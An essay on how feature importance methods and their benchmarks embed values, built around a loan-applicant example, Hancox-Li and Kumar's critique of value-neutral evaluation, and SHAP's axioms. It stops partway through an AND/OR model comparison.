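# Values in Feature Importance Methods and in the Benchmarks That Judge Them

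## Feature importance, and what it means for a method to embed values

A feature importance method assigns each input of a machine-learning model a number for its influence on the model's output. The inputs, called features, might be an applicant's income and debts in a bank's credit model, or the individual pixels in an image classifier. Hancox-Li and Kumar (2021), in *Epistemic values in feature importance methods*, apply the term to any such assignment of numbers, provided the model has learned from data. The methods belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of complex models understandable to people. They are popular because deep neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees are too complicated for anyone to read the reasons for a prediction directly from the model.

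Before the field existed, statisticians were already using measures of importance to decide which variables a model could do without. According to Hancox-Li and Kumar, the statistician Leo Breiman then repurposed the idea. He defined a variable as important if deleting it seriously harms the model's predictions, whether or not the model describes the process that produced the data. His procedure simulates deletion by shuffling the variable's values among the cases and measuring how much worse the model predicts afterwards.

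### One applicant and three features

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants on monthly income, monthly debt payments and years in their current job. Its model starts from 40 points, adds 10 for every $1,000 of income, subtracts 20 for every $1,000 of debt payments and adds 2 for every year in the job. The bank lends to anyone with 70 points or more. Ana earns $3,000, pays $500 on her debts and started her job a year ago. Her score is 40 + 30 − 10 + 2 = 62, so the bank refuses her.

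How much Ana's income mattered depends on the comparison. It added 30 points compared with somebody who earns nothing, but other comparisons are just as easy to make.

| Income in the comparison | Ana's score with that income | Effect of her actual income on the score | Effect on the decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 (no income) | 32 | +30 | none, refusal either way |
| $3,000 (average in her occupation) | 62 | 0 | none, refusal either way |
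| $4,000 (average applicant) | 72 | −10 | refusal instead of approval |
| $5,000 (average approved applicant) | 82 | −20 | refusal instead of approval |

All four rows are correct, and they describe the same woman and the same model. Whether income helped her, hurt her or did nothing depends on the reference value, or baseline.

A feature's importance also depends on which output is being explained. If the average applicant has spent four years in the job, Ana's single year lowers her score by 6 points, so job tenure matters for her score. With four years she would have scored 68, which is still a refusal, so tenure alone made no difference to the decision. A third possible output is the model's error, where the question is whether knowing Ana's income improved the prediction of whether she would repay.

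This model is easier to explain than most because each feature adds its points regardless of the other two. If income added points only after two years in the job, the effect of changing Ana's income would depend on whether her tenure had already been changed. A method then needs a rule for combining these results. The best-known rule is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be changed.

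Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) show in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 existing methods differ in these three respects: how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they explain and how they summarise the feature's influence. By recombining the options, they built more than 60 new methods. They write that the differences among methods are often "minor, interchangeable design choices". A programmer can often swap one choice for another in a line of code, but "minor" is harder to accept in Ana's case, where one swap turns her income from her main asset into the reason she was refused.

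Every score in the table is local, meaning that it concerns one prediction. A global score, such as the one Breiman's shuffling produces, describes the model's behaviour over a whole population. A feature's local and global scores can differ. An applicant who earns exactly $4,000 gets a local income score of zero against the average applicant, even if income moves more people's scores than any other feature. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggest that global knowledge suits scientific understanding and the search for bias, while local knowledge suits someone who needs a justification for a particular decision, such as a rejected loan.

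### Who asks for an explanation

The right comparison depends on what the person asking plans to do with the answer. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argue that it makes little sense to call a system interpretable without saying who has to interpret it. One of their scenarios is a loan application, and five parties to such a decision matter here.

The developer builds the model and wants it to predict better. Importance scores help her find errors in the training data and features she can drop, and she can handle plenty of technical detail. An auditor checks a model that somebody else built, looking for unsound or discriminatory reasoning across many applicants, so a global score will often be more useful than Ana's.

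The regulator wants to hold the bank to account, but official bodies differ on what that requires. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, compares their definitions of explainability. US agencies define it as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs. The OECD's principles call for easily understood information that lets affected people see how the system reached its result. A bank could satisfy the US definition with a technical file that Ana couldn't understand.

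Professional users, such as loan officers and fraud analysts, work with the model's outputs case by case. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes what different staff need from a fraud-detection system that handles about 4.2 million transactions a day. The analysts want feature-level explanations that help them override the model quickly and correctly. Compliance officers want tamper-evident logs that let them reconstruct a blocked payment long afterwards.

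Finally, Ana, the decision subject, may want to contest the refusal or learn what to change before she applies again. To learn what to change, she hardly needs importance scores. She needs to know that another $800 a month would have brought her to 70 points. She might also want to know why she is not credit-worthy. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) distinguish this from the question of why the system denied someone credit. If the model relies on a proxy that predicts repayment well without causing it, even a perfect explanation of the denial won't tell her why she is not credit-worthy.

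Some of these needs conflict. Once Ana learns that $3,800 would have been enough, she also knows something about the bank's threshold. Tomsett and colleagues point out that a lender may worry that applicants who understand its system too well will game it. The same conflict appears in Martens and colleagues' catalogue of bad explanations. They fault one explanation for stating the income an applicant would have needed, because this reveals the bank's proprietary threshold. Yet they fault another for listing the top 100 features, because the applicant would have been better served by a statement of the extra income she needed. Whether such a statement is a good explanation depends on whether one favors the bank's interests or the applicant's.

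### Three ways to test an explanation

If explanations serve such different purposes, it matters how researchers decide that one is better than another. Doshi-Velez and Kim sort ways of evaluating explanations into three levels, by how closely the test resembles real use.

In application-grounded evaluation, real users, usually experts, do the real task or a shortened version of it. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the explanation in front of them, and the researcher measures whether the diagnoses improve. For Ana's bank, the test might be whether loan officers catch more of the model's mistakes. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding comparison with how well explanations written by other people help with the same task. Such studies are slow and expensive, but they directly test whether the explanation serves its purpose.

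Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task, so researchers can recruit laypeople in larger numbers. Participants might pick the better of two explanations, or predict the model's output from an input and an explanation. In a harder variant, they say what would have to change for the model to give a different output, which is close to Ana's problem. The drawback is that researchers must assume success on the simple task carries over to the real one.

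In functional evaluation, the researcher scores explanations with a formula that stands in for quality, such as how few features an explanation uses, and runs no experiments on people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once human experiments have validated the class of model or the property in question, though they also allow it for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical. The score's credibility therefore depends mostly on studies of the other two kinds. Doshi-Velez and Kim say it is still an open problem which formulas are good stand-ins for which real applications.

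In practice, functional evaluation is far more common than studies with people. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes it as the dominant approach in the current literature. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had wording in their titles or abstracts that suggested human testing, and only 128 of those, 0.7% of all the papers found, reported a study with people.

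That percentage is almost certainly too low. The search would miss a paper that describes its user study only in the body of the text, and the 18,254 include many papers that propose no method to test. Suh and colleagues calculate that a tenfold error would still leave the share at 7%. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), an earlier review, found that 58% of its papers applied quantitative evaluation and 33% offered only anecdotal evidence. Suh and colleagues report that it covered 300 papers from leading conferences and that one in five tested with users. Whether the share is one in five or one in 140, most methods are published without a test on the people they are meant to help.

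There is still a good reason to compute scores: people are poor judges of whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately represents the model's behaviour. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) note in *Unifying VXAI* that when an explanation looks odd, a viewer cannot tell whether the explanation method failed or the model really does reason oddly. They still call human evaluation the gold standard for whether explanations help people, but they want separate, computed tests of faithfulness. Their review of 362 publications found little agreement on which tests to use, with 41 groups of measures left even after they merged similar ones.

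### Epistemic values

With 41 groups of measures to choose from, somebody has to decide which qualities count. Philosophers of science use the term epistemic values, or cognitive values, for the qualities that people prize in knowledge or explanation, such as accuracy, simplicity and breadth of scope. They usually contrast these with contextual values, which are moral, social or political. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* illustrates the need for judgement with a curve drawn through data points. A complicated curve fits the points more closely and a simple one is easier to grasp, but the data do not determine how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. Many philosophers regard this judgement as harmless because they take accuracy and simplicity to be signs of truth.

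In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn names five criteria that scientists share: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He argues that sharing them does not settle disputes, because each is imprecise and they can conflict. Copernicus's astronomy needed fewer circles than Ptolemy's to describe the rough motions of the planets, but computing a planet's position took no less work, so whether it was simpler depended on the measure. Even if simplicity favoured Copernicus, consistency with the physics of the day favoured Ptolemy. The philosopher Helen Longino goes further in *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, arguing that evidence supports a hypothesis only with the help of background assumptions, through which social values can enter. She wants philosophers to ask which values play a role, and whose, instead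 of whether any do.

Only part of this carries over to feature importance. Kuhn and Longino are concerned with a gap between evidence and theory, and Ana's case has no such gap because anyone can see the whole formula. There are still four defensible answers about her income, because there are four questions. Longino's argument that truth alone cannot guide an inquiry does apply directly, since researchers always look for particular truths, determined by their questions and the uses they have in mind.

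### Four things an "embedded value" might be

Hancox-Li and Kumar complain that papers describe properties of a method as desirable without saying to whom or for what purposes. The conclusion from this that the method "embeds values" is ambiguous, because the phrase can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

Saying that a method embeds values may mean that it reflects a *preferred epistemic quality*. For example, a designer might insist that the scores add up neatly, even though this hides how two features interact. This is a value judgement in Kuhn's sense, even if nobody's interests are at stake. To show that a designer has made such a judgement, one has to identify the rival quality they gave up.

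It may refer to a *choice of question*. The baselines in Ana's table are choices of this kind, and so is the decision to explain her score instead of the refusal. *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (Kasirzadeh, 2021) shows that the choice begins earlier, with what to ask about. When an algorithm rejects a job candidate, one can ask about the training data, the learning process, the learned function, the way the system represents the candidate, or the candidate's particular features. Feature-based explanations address only some of these. A method that does not address the training data is not wrong for that reason, but it will not help a candidate whose complaint is about the training data.

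A *favoured interest* is a stronger charge, namely that a choice serves one party at another's expense, as when a bank withholds the income threshold that Ana could have used. Mathematics cannot establish this, because it depends on who receives the explanation, what they do with it and how they would have fared under the alternative. The charge does not require bad intent, since a developer may simply build what developers find useful.

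The last possibility is *mere convenience*. Hancox-Li and Kumar quote the statisticians Giles Hooker and Lucas Mentch on why Breiman's style of importance measure lasted: it takes little computation, works with any model and has no settings to tune. The fraud-detection system must score a transaction and explain the result within 200 milliseconds, which rules out slow methods however good they are. Such constraints hardly amount to a theory of what explanation is for, but they can still do damage. If a software package compares every applicant's income with zero by default, and the bank's programmer leaves the setting alone, Ana will read that her income counted in her favour.

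## Hancox-Li and Kumar's case against value-neutral evaluation

The bank's programmer can leave a default setting alone because he assumes somebody has already worked out what makes an explanation good. Hancox-Li and Kumar think nobody can work that out without asking who will use the explanation and for what. They criticize value-neutral evaluation, in which researchers judge methods as if the results didn't depend on any view about whose needs or which purposes matter. They think every feature importance method contains values, and they object that the people who design and rank the methods rarely acknowledge this.

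A benchmark here is a fixed set of tests researchers use to compare methods. Hancox-Li and Kumar don't number their premises, but their argument is roughly as follows.

1. Papers that propose methods call certain properties "desirable" without saying to whom, for what purpose or for what kind of data.
2. People use explanations for different purposes, and a property that serves one purpose may be useless or harmful for another.
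3. Therefore a property is desirable only relative to a user and a purpose.
4. A fixed list of properties, or a single benchmark, judges every method by the same standard whatever the user and purpose.
5. Therefore no fixed list or benchmark ranks the methods correctly for everyone.
6. Anyone who imposes one standard anyway puts some people's purposes ahead of others', and that is a value judgement.
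7. Therefore a ranking that its authors present as neutral contains a value judgement they have neither stated nor defended.

Hancox-Li and Kumar's argument depends mainly on the claim that people use explanations for different purposes. For example, a data scientist can use a list of the most influential features to decide which ones to keep, but a rejected customer gains little from the list if she cannot change any of them. They think the problem is more acute for model explanations than in the natural sciences. Scientists judge a hypothesis partly by how well it fits into a coherent description of the world, whereas much of the value of a model's explanation comes from its practical use. People who ask for an explanation are also often demanding accountability as well as information, which makes the request partly ethical from the start.

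The fact that purposes differ does not prove that no single ranking is right for everyone. One method could in principle be the best for every purpose, and then a single ranking would mislead nobody about which method to choose. Hancox-Li and Kumar need cases in which one method beats another for developers and loses to it for applicants, but their evidence doesn't include any. They cite one user study in which SHAP, a popular method based on the Shapley value, did little to help data scientists spot obvious problems in their data, and another in which SHAP's explanations matched human intuition well. But a rival method might have done worse than SHAP at both tasks.

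Ana's case is a better example. The statement about another $800 a month helps her more than importance scores do, but it is nearly worthless to a developer looking for errors in the training data. Such reversals are probably common, though only experiments can show how common. Hancox-Li and Kumar say, more cautiously, that without studies comparing methods across purposes, it is not obvious that the best method for communicating with laypeople is also the best for debugging. That puts the burden of proof on whoever publishes the ranking, which seems right.

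### Situated knowledge

Hancox-Li and Kumar take their suspicion of universal standards from feminist epistemology, which studies how gender, and social position more broadly, affect what people know and whom others believe. Its central concept, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science*, is situated knowledge, or knowledge that reflects the knower's particular perspective. For example, a thief sees a lock as a frustrating obstacle while its owner sees it as a source of security, and neither is mistaken.

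The opposite ideal is the "view from nowhere", a description of the world that does not depend on the describer's position. Haraway (1988), in *Situated Knowledges*, calls pretending to have such a view the "god trick". She argues that even satellite cameras and electron microscopes have particular ways of seeing. She concludes that only a partial perspective can be objective, because a researcher can be criticized and held accountable for what she sees only if she admits where she is looking from.

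Haraway also rejects relativism, the doctrine that every view is as good as every other, though this position can sound relativist. She describes growing uneasy with theories that reduce science to rhetoric and power, and insists on "faithful accounts of a 'real' world". Kukla (2008) defines objectivity as accountability to the real and says different standpoints give different access to objective truths. Harding (2015), in *Objectivity for sciences from below*, recommends starting research from the daily lives of vulnerable groups, but keeps the conventional requirement to be fair to the data and to one's severest critics.

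The table of Ana's comparisons shows how both halves of this position can be true. Which row matters depends on who is asking, but anyone who reported that Ana would have scored 50 with no income would be wrong.

Standpoint theory goes further and holds that some positions give better access to certain truths. Nobody disputes the mildest form of this claim, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with the example that mechanics know better than car owners what is wrong with a car. Standpoint theorists claim that subordinated groups have a similar advantage in understanding their own subordination. Hancox-Li and Kumar rely on this claim when they suggest that people whom algorithms marginalise may notice harms that more privileged people overlook. Longino objected that the theory cannot determine which standpoints deserve this privilege without circular reasoning. According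 to the Encyclopedia, most feminist epistemologists now reject automatic privilege for any standpoint and claim only that a subordinate position sometimes helps with particular problems.

That modest version applies easily to lending. Ana may know, though the bank's programmer does not, that her employer never gives raises of $800 a month, so she would have to change jobs to earn that much more. Her tenure would then fall from one year to zero, she would lose 2 points, and the bank would refuse her again with a score of 68. Hancox-Li and Kumar make the same complaint about a published test on loan data in which researchers changed an applicant's features one at a time.

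### The recipe for a paper, and the software

Hancox-Li and Kumar argue that much research leaves the user out partly because of a recipe they find in a large proportion of papers. First, researchers propose a new way to explain black-box models, whose inner workings are too complex or inaccessible to read. Next, they show that the method has certain desirable properties, often by stating the properties as axioms and proving that the method satisfies them. Finally, they run the method on one or more datasets and check that the explanations "make sense".

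Researchers could complete all three steps without involving anyone who needs an explanation. Some add a user study, but they often recruit participants through general online marketplaces such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk and tell them little about why the model makes its predictions or what the explanations are for. For example, they might ask participants to predict the model's output without telling them how it is used. A good result would not show that an explanation helps someone like Ana contest a refusal.

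Hancox-Li and Kumar cite four papers that follow the recipe but do not count the rest, so their phrase "a large proportion" is an impression. Suh and colleagues later found that few papers report human tests, which fits that impression well. The recipe would be a sensible division of labour if other researchers then tested who benefits from the properties. Without such tests, "desirable" rests on the proposers' own intuition. Hancox-Li and Kumar object that the proposers treat this intuition as universal, even for demanding requirements such as additivity, which can misrepresent features that interact.

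Hancox-Li and Kumar make a related criticism of the software. Programmers favor modular design, in which a component hides its details behind a simple interface. A data scientist can therefore call one function and get a chart of importance scores without learning how the function simulates a missing feature. Hiding such details is good practice in most software, but Hancox-Li and Kumar argue that it is not a neutral decision here, because experts still disagree about what the details should be. They cite a study in which many data scientists trusted charts they could not describe.

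The criticism seems right about silent defaults but too broad about modularity. A package that required the programmer to choose a baseline would be just as modular as one that silently defaulted to zero. It would be slightly less convenient, but the programmer would be aware of the choice.

### The remedies and their later versions

Hancox-Li and Kumar want researchers to test explanations on people who are trying to solve real problems, with separate studies for different kinds of user. They also want researchers to find out what users need in a particular setting before designing a method. The usual order is to derive a method from axioms and then validate it with a study.

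In *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (XAI means explainable AI), Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) turn this demand into a procedure in which a designer asks who needs the explanation, what needs explaining and how to deliver it. They sort users into developers, operators such as doctors and bankers, validators such as auditors, and subjects such as patients and customers. For each group, they record its goals and how much it knows about the domain and the technology. They also criticize researchers who pursue faithfulness for often putting the model's internal logic ahead of what is relevant to the user.

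Their worked example is an imagined hospital model that estimates a heart-failure patient's risk of readmission within 30 days. They choose a clinician as the user, the factors behind one patient's risk as the content, and a ranked bar chart of SHAP scores as the format. They record what each choice leaves out. Because the explanation is for the clinician, the patient doesn't get one. If the number of earlier hospital stays partly reflects poverty, the chart will still show it as another medical factor.

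These notes are useful, but the designer still ends up with a chart that a colleague who reflected less might have produced. Dhar and colleagues' own guide, which they offer only as a starting point, matches methods like SHAP with developers and validators, not with operators such as clinicians. They expect the presentation to make up for the mismatch. Their procedure doesn't tell the designer when an omission is serious enough to require a different choice.

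Of the proposed remedies, participation owes the most to standpoint theory. Hancox-Li and Kumar want the people a model is used to judge, especially marginalised people, to help design its explanations, because data scientists are unlikely to have had the same experiences. They concede that participation will not solve every problem. *Ameliorating Algorithmic Bias, or Why Explainable AI Needs Feminist Philosophy* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) makes a more specific case for participation, arguing against the belief that technical experts can detect and interpret bias more or less on their own. Every explanation method simplifies the model, so it can reveal only the biases that its simplifications preserve. Experts who do not know what a bias looks like may choose a simplification that hides it.

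To illustrate this, Huang and colleagues generated 120 job applications with five features: teamwork skills, relevant experience, willingness to work nights, gender and race. They trained a neural network on hiring decisions that were neutral toward Black men, white men and white women but strongly biased against Black women. The network rejected all ten Black women, although the average rejection rate was 72% and the four groups had identical average qualifications.

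Huang and colleagues then examined the network as a technical team might. They computed SHAP scores for all 120 applicants and averaged the absolute values for each feature. Night work and experience had the highest averages, while race and gender seemed to play only a minor role. A team would have had some reason to dismiss these small values as noise, because a second network, trained on data with no racial or gender bias, also produced small scores for both.

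The average hid the bias partly because it affected only one applicant in twelve. If race had scored 0.36 for each of the ten Black women and zero for everyone else, its average would have been 0.03. SHAP also scores race and gender separately, so no score corresponds to being a Black woman. When Huang and colleagues averaged over these ten women alone, both features scored much higher.

The example is good evidence that a summary can hide exactly what an auditor is looking for, but it is weaker evidence for participation. In the scenario, the team fixes the problem by taking a different average, which any technical expert could do. The team thinks of this after learning about intersectionality, the theory that a person's social identities combine to shape how others treat them. They could have learned that from a textbook, without any Black woman taking part.

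Huang and colleagues reply that many biases are not well known outside the groups that suffer from them. That is plausible, but the bias they chose is well documented. They cite a lawsuit over General Motors' dismissal of Black women from a St. Louis plant in 1974, which a judge threw out because the company employed white women and Black men. A better test of participation would involve a bias the experts had never heard of.

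Hancox-Li and Kumar also want displays that discourage users from trusting a single answer. They borrow "seamful" design, which leaves the joins in a system visible. A chart might mark the scores of strongly correlated features as uncertain, or an interface might show several explanations of the same model side by side. If Ana saw her income scored against two baselines, she would be less likely to treat either score as definitive. Another of their examples is an artwork that represents the frequencies of different kinds of email by the shape of a plant, so that viewers have to think about what they are seeing, although an applicant with a deadline for her appeal would probably prefer numbers.

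Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji (2026), in *Emergent, not Immanent*, give such displays a more radical justification. They argue that most researchers treat an explanation as something that already exists inside the model and only needs a tool to extract it. Drawing on the theorist Karen Barad, they hold that explanations emerge from the model, the tool, the person and the context together. They imagine an interface for a system that generates music from text. A musician trains several probes, small classifiers that detect musical concepts in the model's internal activity. One probe classifies a passage for strings as the main melody, another as accompaniment and a third as background texture. The interface shows the disagreement instead of averaging the results, and the musician may end up redefining the concepts.

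Morreale and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is conceptual and that they have not studied it in use. The theory is also stronger than the displays require, because different questions have different answers, and that is reason enough to show more than one. They suggest that an explanation gains credibility when different methods repeatedly converge on it. This is often sensible, but two methods that both score race and gender separately could agree and still miss the bias in Huang and colleagues' example.

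### Does dependence on purpose mean dependence on values?

A defender of benchmarks can accept that evaluation depends on purpose and still deny that it involves values. If Ana asks what income would have brought her to 70 points with everything else unchanged, the answer is $3,800, regardless of anyone's politics. If a team wants to know whether a network mistreats Black women, averaging over Black women is plainly better than averaging over everybody. On this view, Hancox-Li and Kumar have shown that a ranking is incomplete until somebody states its purpose, but not that it contains a value judgement.

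I think this objection is largely right, and many feminist epistemologists could accept most of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a division of labour in which evidence helps inquirers find out what is true, while social values help them select and arrange truths for practical use. On that view, inquirers would use evidence to judge how well a method serves a fixed purpose.

Values still enter in two places. Somebody has to choose the purpose, and where the parties' interests conflict, as they do over the bank's income threshold, the choice favours one of them. Stated purposes are also often too vague to determine a measure. For example, a team that wants to detect racial bias has to decide how high the score for race must be before it investigates. A lower cutoff catches more discrimination but produces more false alarms. The team cannot choose a cutoff from the data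 alone, because the choice also depends on how bad it judges each kind of mistake to be. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

But neither point applies to every benchmark. If a developer ranks methods by how many planted errors they help her find, and says that this is her criterion, she has made no value judgement that should worry an applicant. Anyone who claims that a benchmark puts some people's purposes ahead of others' therefore has to show it for that particular benchmark.

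### Should researchers give up benchmarks?

Hancox-Li and Kumar are not quite consistent about benchmarks. When they discuss evaluation, they say that researchers should use benchmarks "with extreme caution" or avoid them, but in their conclusion they mention only resisting the temptation to create them. The stronger advice doesn't follow from their argument, which concerns benchmarks presented as suitable for everyone and doesn't apply to a benchmark whose users, task and data are specified. Their example is also doubtful. They cite Doshi-Velez and Kim as aspiring to a universal benchmark, but Doshi-Velez and Kim leave open which formulas suit which applications.

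The best reply is that researchers will forget the label. A score is easier to repeat than the conditions under which it is meaningful, so people may end up using a benchmark built for developers to certify the explanations that applicants receive. Hancox-Li and Kumar also fear that a few fixed tests will push new methods in a few directions, and they note that even organisers of machine-learning competitions admit that competing on a fixed metric can become meaningless after a while. These predictions about researchers' behaviour are reasonable, and they support having several benchmarks and retiring old ones, but they do not show that researchers would do better with none.

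Having no common tests would also carry a risk. Under the three-step recipe, researchers who propose a method choose the properties and datasets, then judge for themselves whether the explanations make sense. With that much freedom, they can usually find a test that makes their method look good. Contextual studies leave them the same freedom, since they can also pick users and tasks that favor their method. Common tests reduce this freedom. Hancox-Li and Kumar grant that comparison is easier without context, but they do not address this problem.

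Feminist epistemology offers Hancox-Li and Kumar a good answer, though it favours shared tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Longino's conditions for an objective community of inquirers. The community must have public venues for criticism, respond to that criticism, treat its members as intellectual equals and have publicly recognised standards of evaluation. These conditions rule out standards that only insiders may question, but without shared standards a critic would have nothing to appeal to when an author prefers a convenient test.

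Hancox-Li and Kumar could therefore propose testing several methods on the same task, such as helping rejected applicants find a change they can actually make. Applicants would help decide what counts as success, and nobody could alter the test after seeing the results. This would be a benchmark that addresses most of their complaints about benchmarks.

### The argument without feminist epistemology

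A reader who rejects feminist epistemology can still accept most of the argument. Anyone can check whether a paper says to whom its properties are desirable. Experiments can test whether users' purposes differ and whether the ranking of methods changes with them. If the ranking does change, it follows logically that no single ranking is right for everyone. One can also ask "interpretable to whom?", as Tomsett and colleagues insist on doing, without a theory of situated knowledge. Ordinary ethics is enough to support the premise that putting one party's purposes ahead of another's is a value judgement.

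The reader would give up the presumption that marginalised people are especially likely to see what others miss, which is the main epistemic reason for seeking them out. The reader would also give up much of Hancox-Li and Kumar's general wariness of formal definitions, and the idea that wanting a universal standard is itself a fault. Participation could still be justified on other grounds. People arguably deserve a say in how a bank explains its decisions about them, and Ana's knowledge that a better-paid job would mean losing a year of tenure is useful to the bank's programmer whether or not he accepts standpoint theory.

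## SHAP: axioms offered as properties every explanation should have

SHAP, the popular method based on the Shapley value, is a good first case for checking whether a paper says who its properties are desirable for. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, with a proof that only one method of a certain kind has three "desirable properties". They don't tie these properties to any particular user or purpose, and they end by saying that "common principles about model interpretation" can inform future methods.

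### From a shared payoff to a prediction

The Shapley value began as an answer to a problem about people. Suppose several partners earn money together and have to divide it, although some contributed more than others. Write v(S) for what a group S of them could earn without the rest. When partner i joins the group, its earnings change by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), which is i's marginal contribution. To find the Shapley value, let the partners arrive one at a time, note what each adds on arrival, and average over every possible order. With n partners, the share of partner i is

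φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that excludes i, and |S| is the number of members in S. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

Lundberg and Lee turn a prediction into a game of this kind by treating the features as the players. They define v(S) as the expected output of the model f when only the features in S are known, v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. With no features known, this is the model's average output, and with all of them known, it is the prediction. The scores therefore divide the difference between the prediction and the average among the features. Someone has to choose which values to fill in for the unknown features, and this choice changes the scores when features are correlated.

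Suppose the average applicant at Ana's bank, who earns $4,000 a month and has been in the same job for four years, has the same debt payments as Ana. The average score is then 78, and Ana's score of 62 is 16 points lower. SHAP gives her income −10, her tenure −6 and her debts 0. Each number is the difference between Ana's value and the average, multiplied by the points the bank gives per unit of that feature. The same calculation works for any linear model with independent inputs. In other models, the order in which features are added matters, and every extra feature doubles the number of groups. Thirty features form more than a billion groups, so software usually estimates the SHAP values.

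### What the uniqueness theorem proves

Game theorists defend the Shapley value by listing axioms that a good division should satisfy.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency | The shares add up to the whole payoff. | Σφᵢ = v(all) − v(∅) |
| Symmetry | Players who add the same amount to every group get the same share. | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S without i and j, then φᵢ = φⱼ |
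| Dummy | A player who never adds anything gets nothing. | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ = 0 |
| Sum of games | A player's share in two games combined is the sum of the shares in each. | φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w) |

Only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. Applied to a model, efficiency means additivity, the requirement that scores sum to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. Game theorists, however, use "additivity" for the fourth axiom, which the table calls "sum of games".

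Game theorists openly treat such axioms as normative. For example, *Fairness in Coalitional Games* (Endriss, 2025), a set of lecture slides, introduces them as "normative properties" that help to settle which division is fair. Fairness is a sensible reason to adopt the axioms when partners have claims on the money being divided, but Ana's income has no claim on her credit score. Applying the axioms to features therefore needs a new justification, presumably that the resulting scores are useful to someone.

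Lundberg and Lee state their own three properties for explanations that give each feature one number and add the numbers up.

- Local accuracy is additivity under another name: f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ, where φ₀ is the average output.
- Missingness requires a score of zero for a feature that is absent from the input. If x′ᵢ is 1 when feature i is present and 0 when it is missing, then x′ᵢ = 0 implies φᵢ = 0.
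- Consistency compares two models. If feature i adds at least as much to every group in the second model as in the first, its score in the second must not be lower. In symbols, if v′(S ∪ {i}) − v′(S) ≥ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) for every S, then φᵢ(v′) ≥ φᵢ(v).

They prove that only the Shapley formula has all three properties. They call this "a strong incentive" to use SHAP values in every method of this type.

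The uniqueness theorem is a reason to use SHAP only for someone who already wants the properties. Consistency has a fairly obvious appeal. If the bank revised its model so that income helped an applicant more in every circumstance, and the income score then fell, a developer comparing the two versions would draw the wrong conclusion. But the theorem gives no reason to want one number per feature, or to want the numbers to sum to a particular total. Uniqueness is not a merit in itself either, because one can usually get a unique method by adding requirements until only one candidate is left.

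The theorem also needs symmetry, the assumption that all features are treated alike, which Lundberg and Lee call redundant in their setting. Consider a rule that always adds the features in the same order, income first, and scores each by what it adds to the prediction at that point. The scores sum correctly, a missing feature gets nothing, and if the model changes so that a feature adds more to every group, its score doesn't fall. This rule has all three properties but is not the Shapley value. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a proposal to restrict the orders so that causes come before their effects. Treating all features alike is a reasonable default, but anyone who thinks that Ana's short tenure explains her low income might prefer a rule that adds tenure first.

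In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every such method makes assumptions. They argue that when two methods disagree, asking which is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. They want researchers to report their assumptions along with the scores. A specialist could then see which choices lie behind Ana's −10, but the reported assumptions wouldn't show Ana whether those choices suit her question.

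### The game theorists' doubts

Even game theorists questioned some of the axioms. Hancox-Li and Kumar report that Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein described some of them as "mathematically convenient", and Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa as "not so innocent". Kumar and colleagues make clear that the criticism was aimed at the axiom about sums of games, which requires a player's share in two combined games to equal the sum of that player's shares in each. Partners who would split the profits of each of two projects in a certain way might bargain quite differently over both at once, so there is no general reason why the shares should add.

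In a linear model, however, the suspect axiom helps to produce informative scores. Kumar and colleagues consider a rule that satisfies the other three axioms. It gives nothing to features that never matter and divides the payoff equally among the rest. For Ana it would give income and tenure −8 each, although her income took away 10 points and her tenure only 6.

Lundberg and Lee don't list the sum of games among their properties. They build on a theorem by the economist H. Peyton Young, who in 1985 derived the same formula from axioms that include a version of consistency. This is a good answer to someone who finds the sum of games arbitrary but consistency sensible. It doesn't address objections to the scores themselves, because the formula is the same.

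### Equal shares under two different rules

The most serious problem with the scores is unrelated to the sum of games. Suppose two other banks use flags instead of points. One flag equals 1 if the applicant's income is low, and the other equals 1 if her tenure is short. An output of 1 means refusal. The first bank refuses applicants who have both flags (AND), and the second refuses applicants who have either (OR). Ana has both, so both banks refuse her. The baseline is an applicant with neither.

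| Flags present | Output of the AND model | Output of the OR model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| Low income only | 0 | 1 |
| Short tenure only | 0 | 1 |
| Both (Ana) | 1 | 1 |

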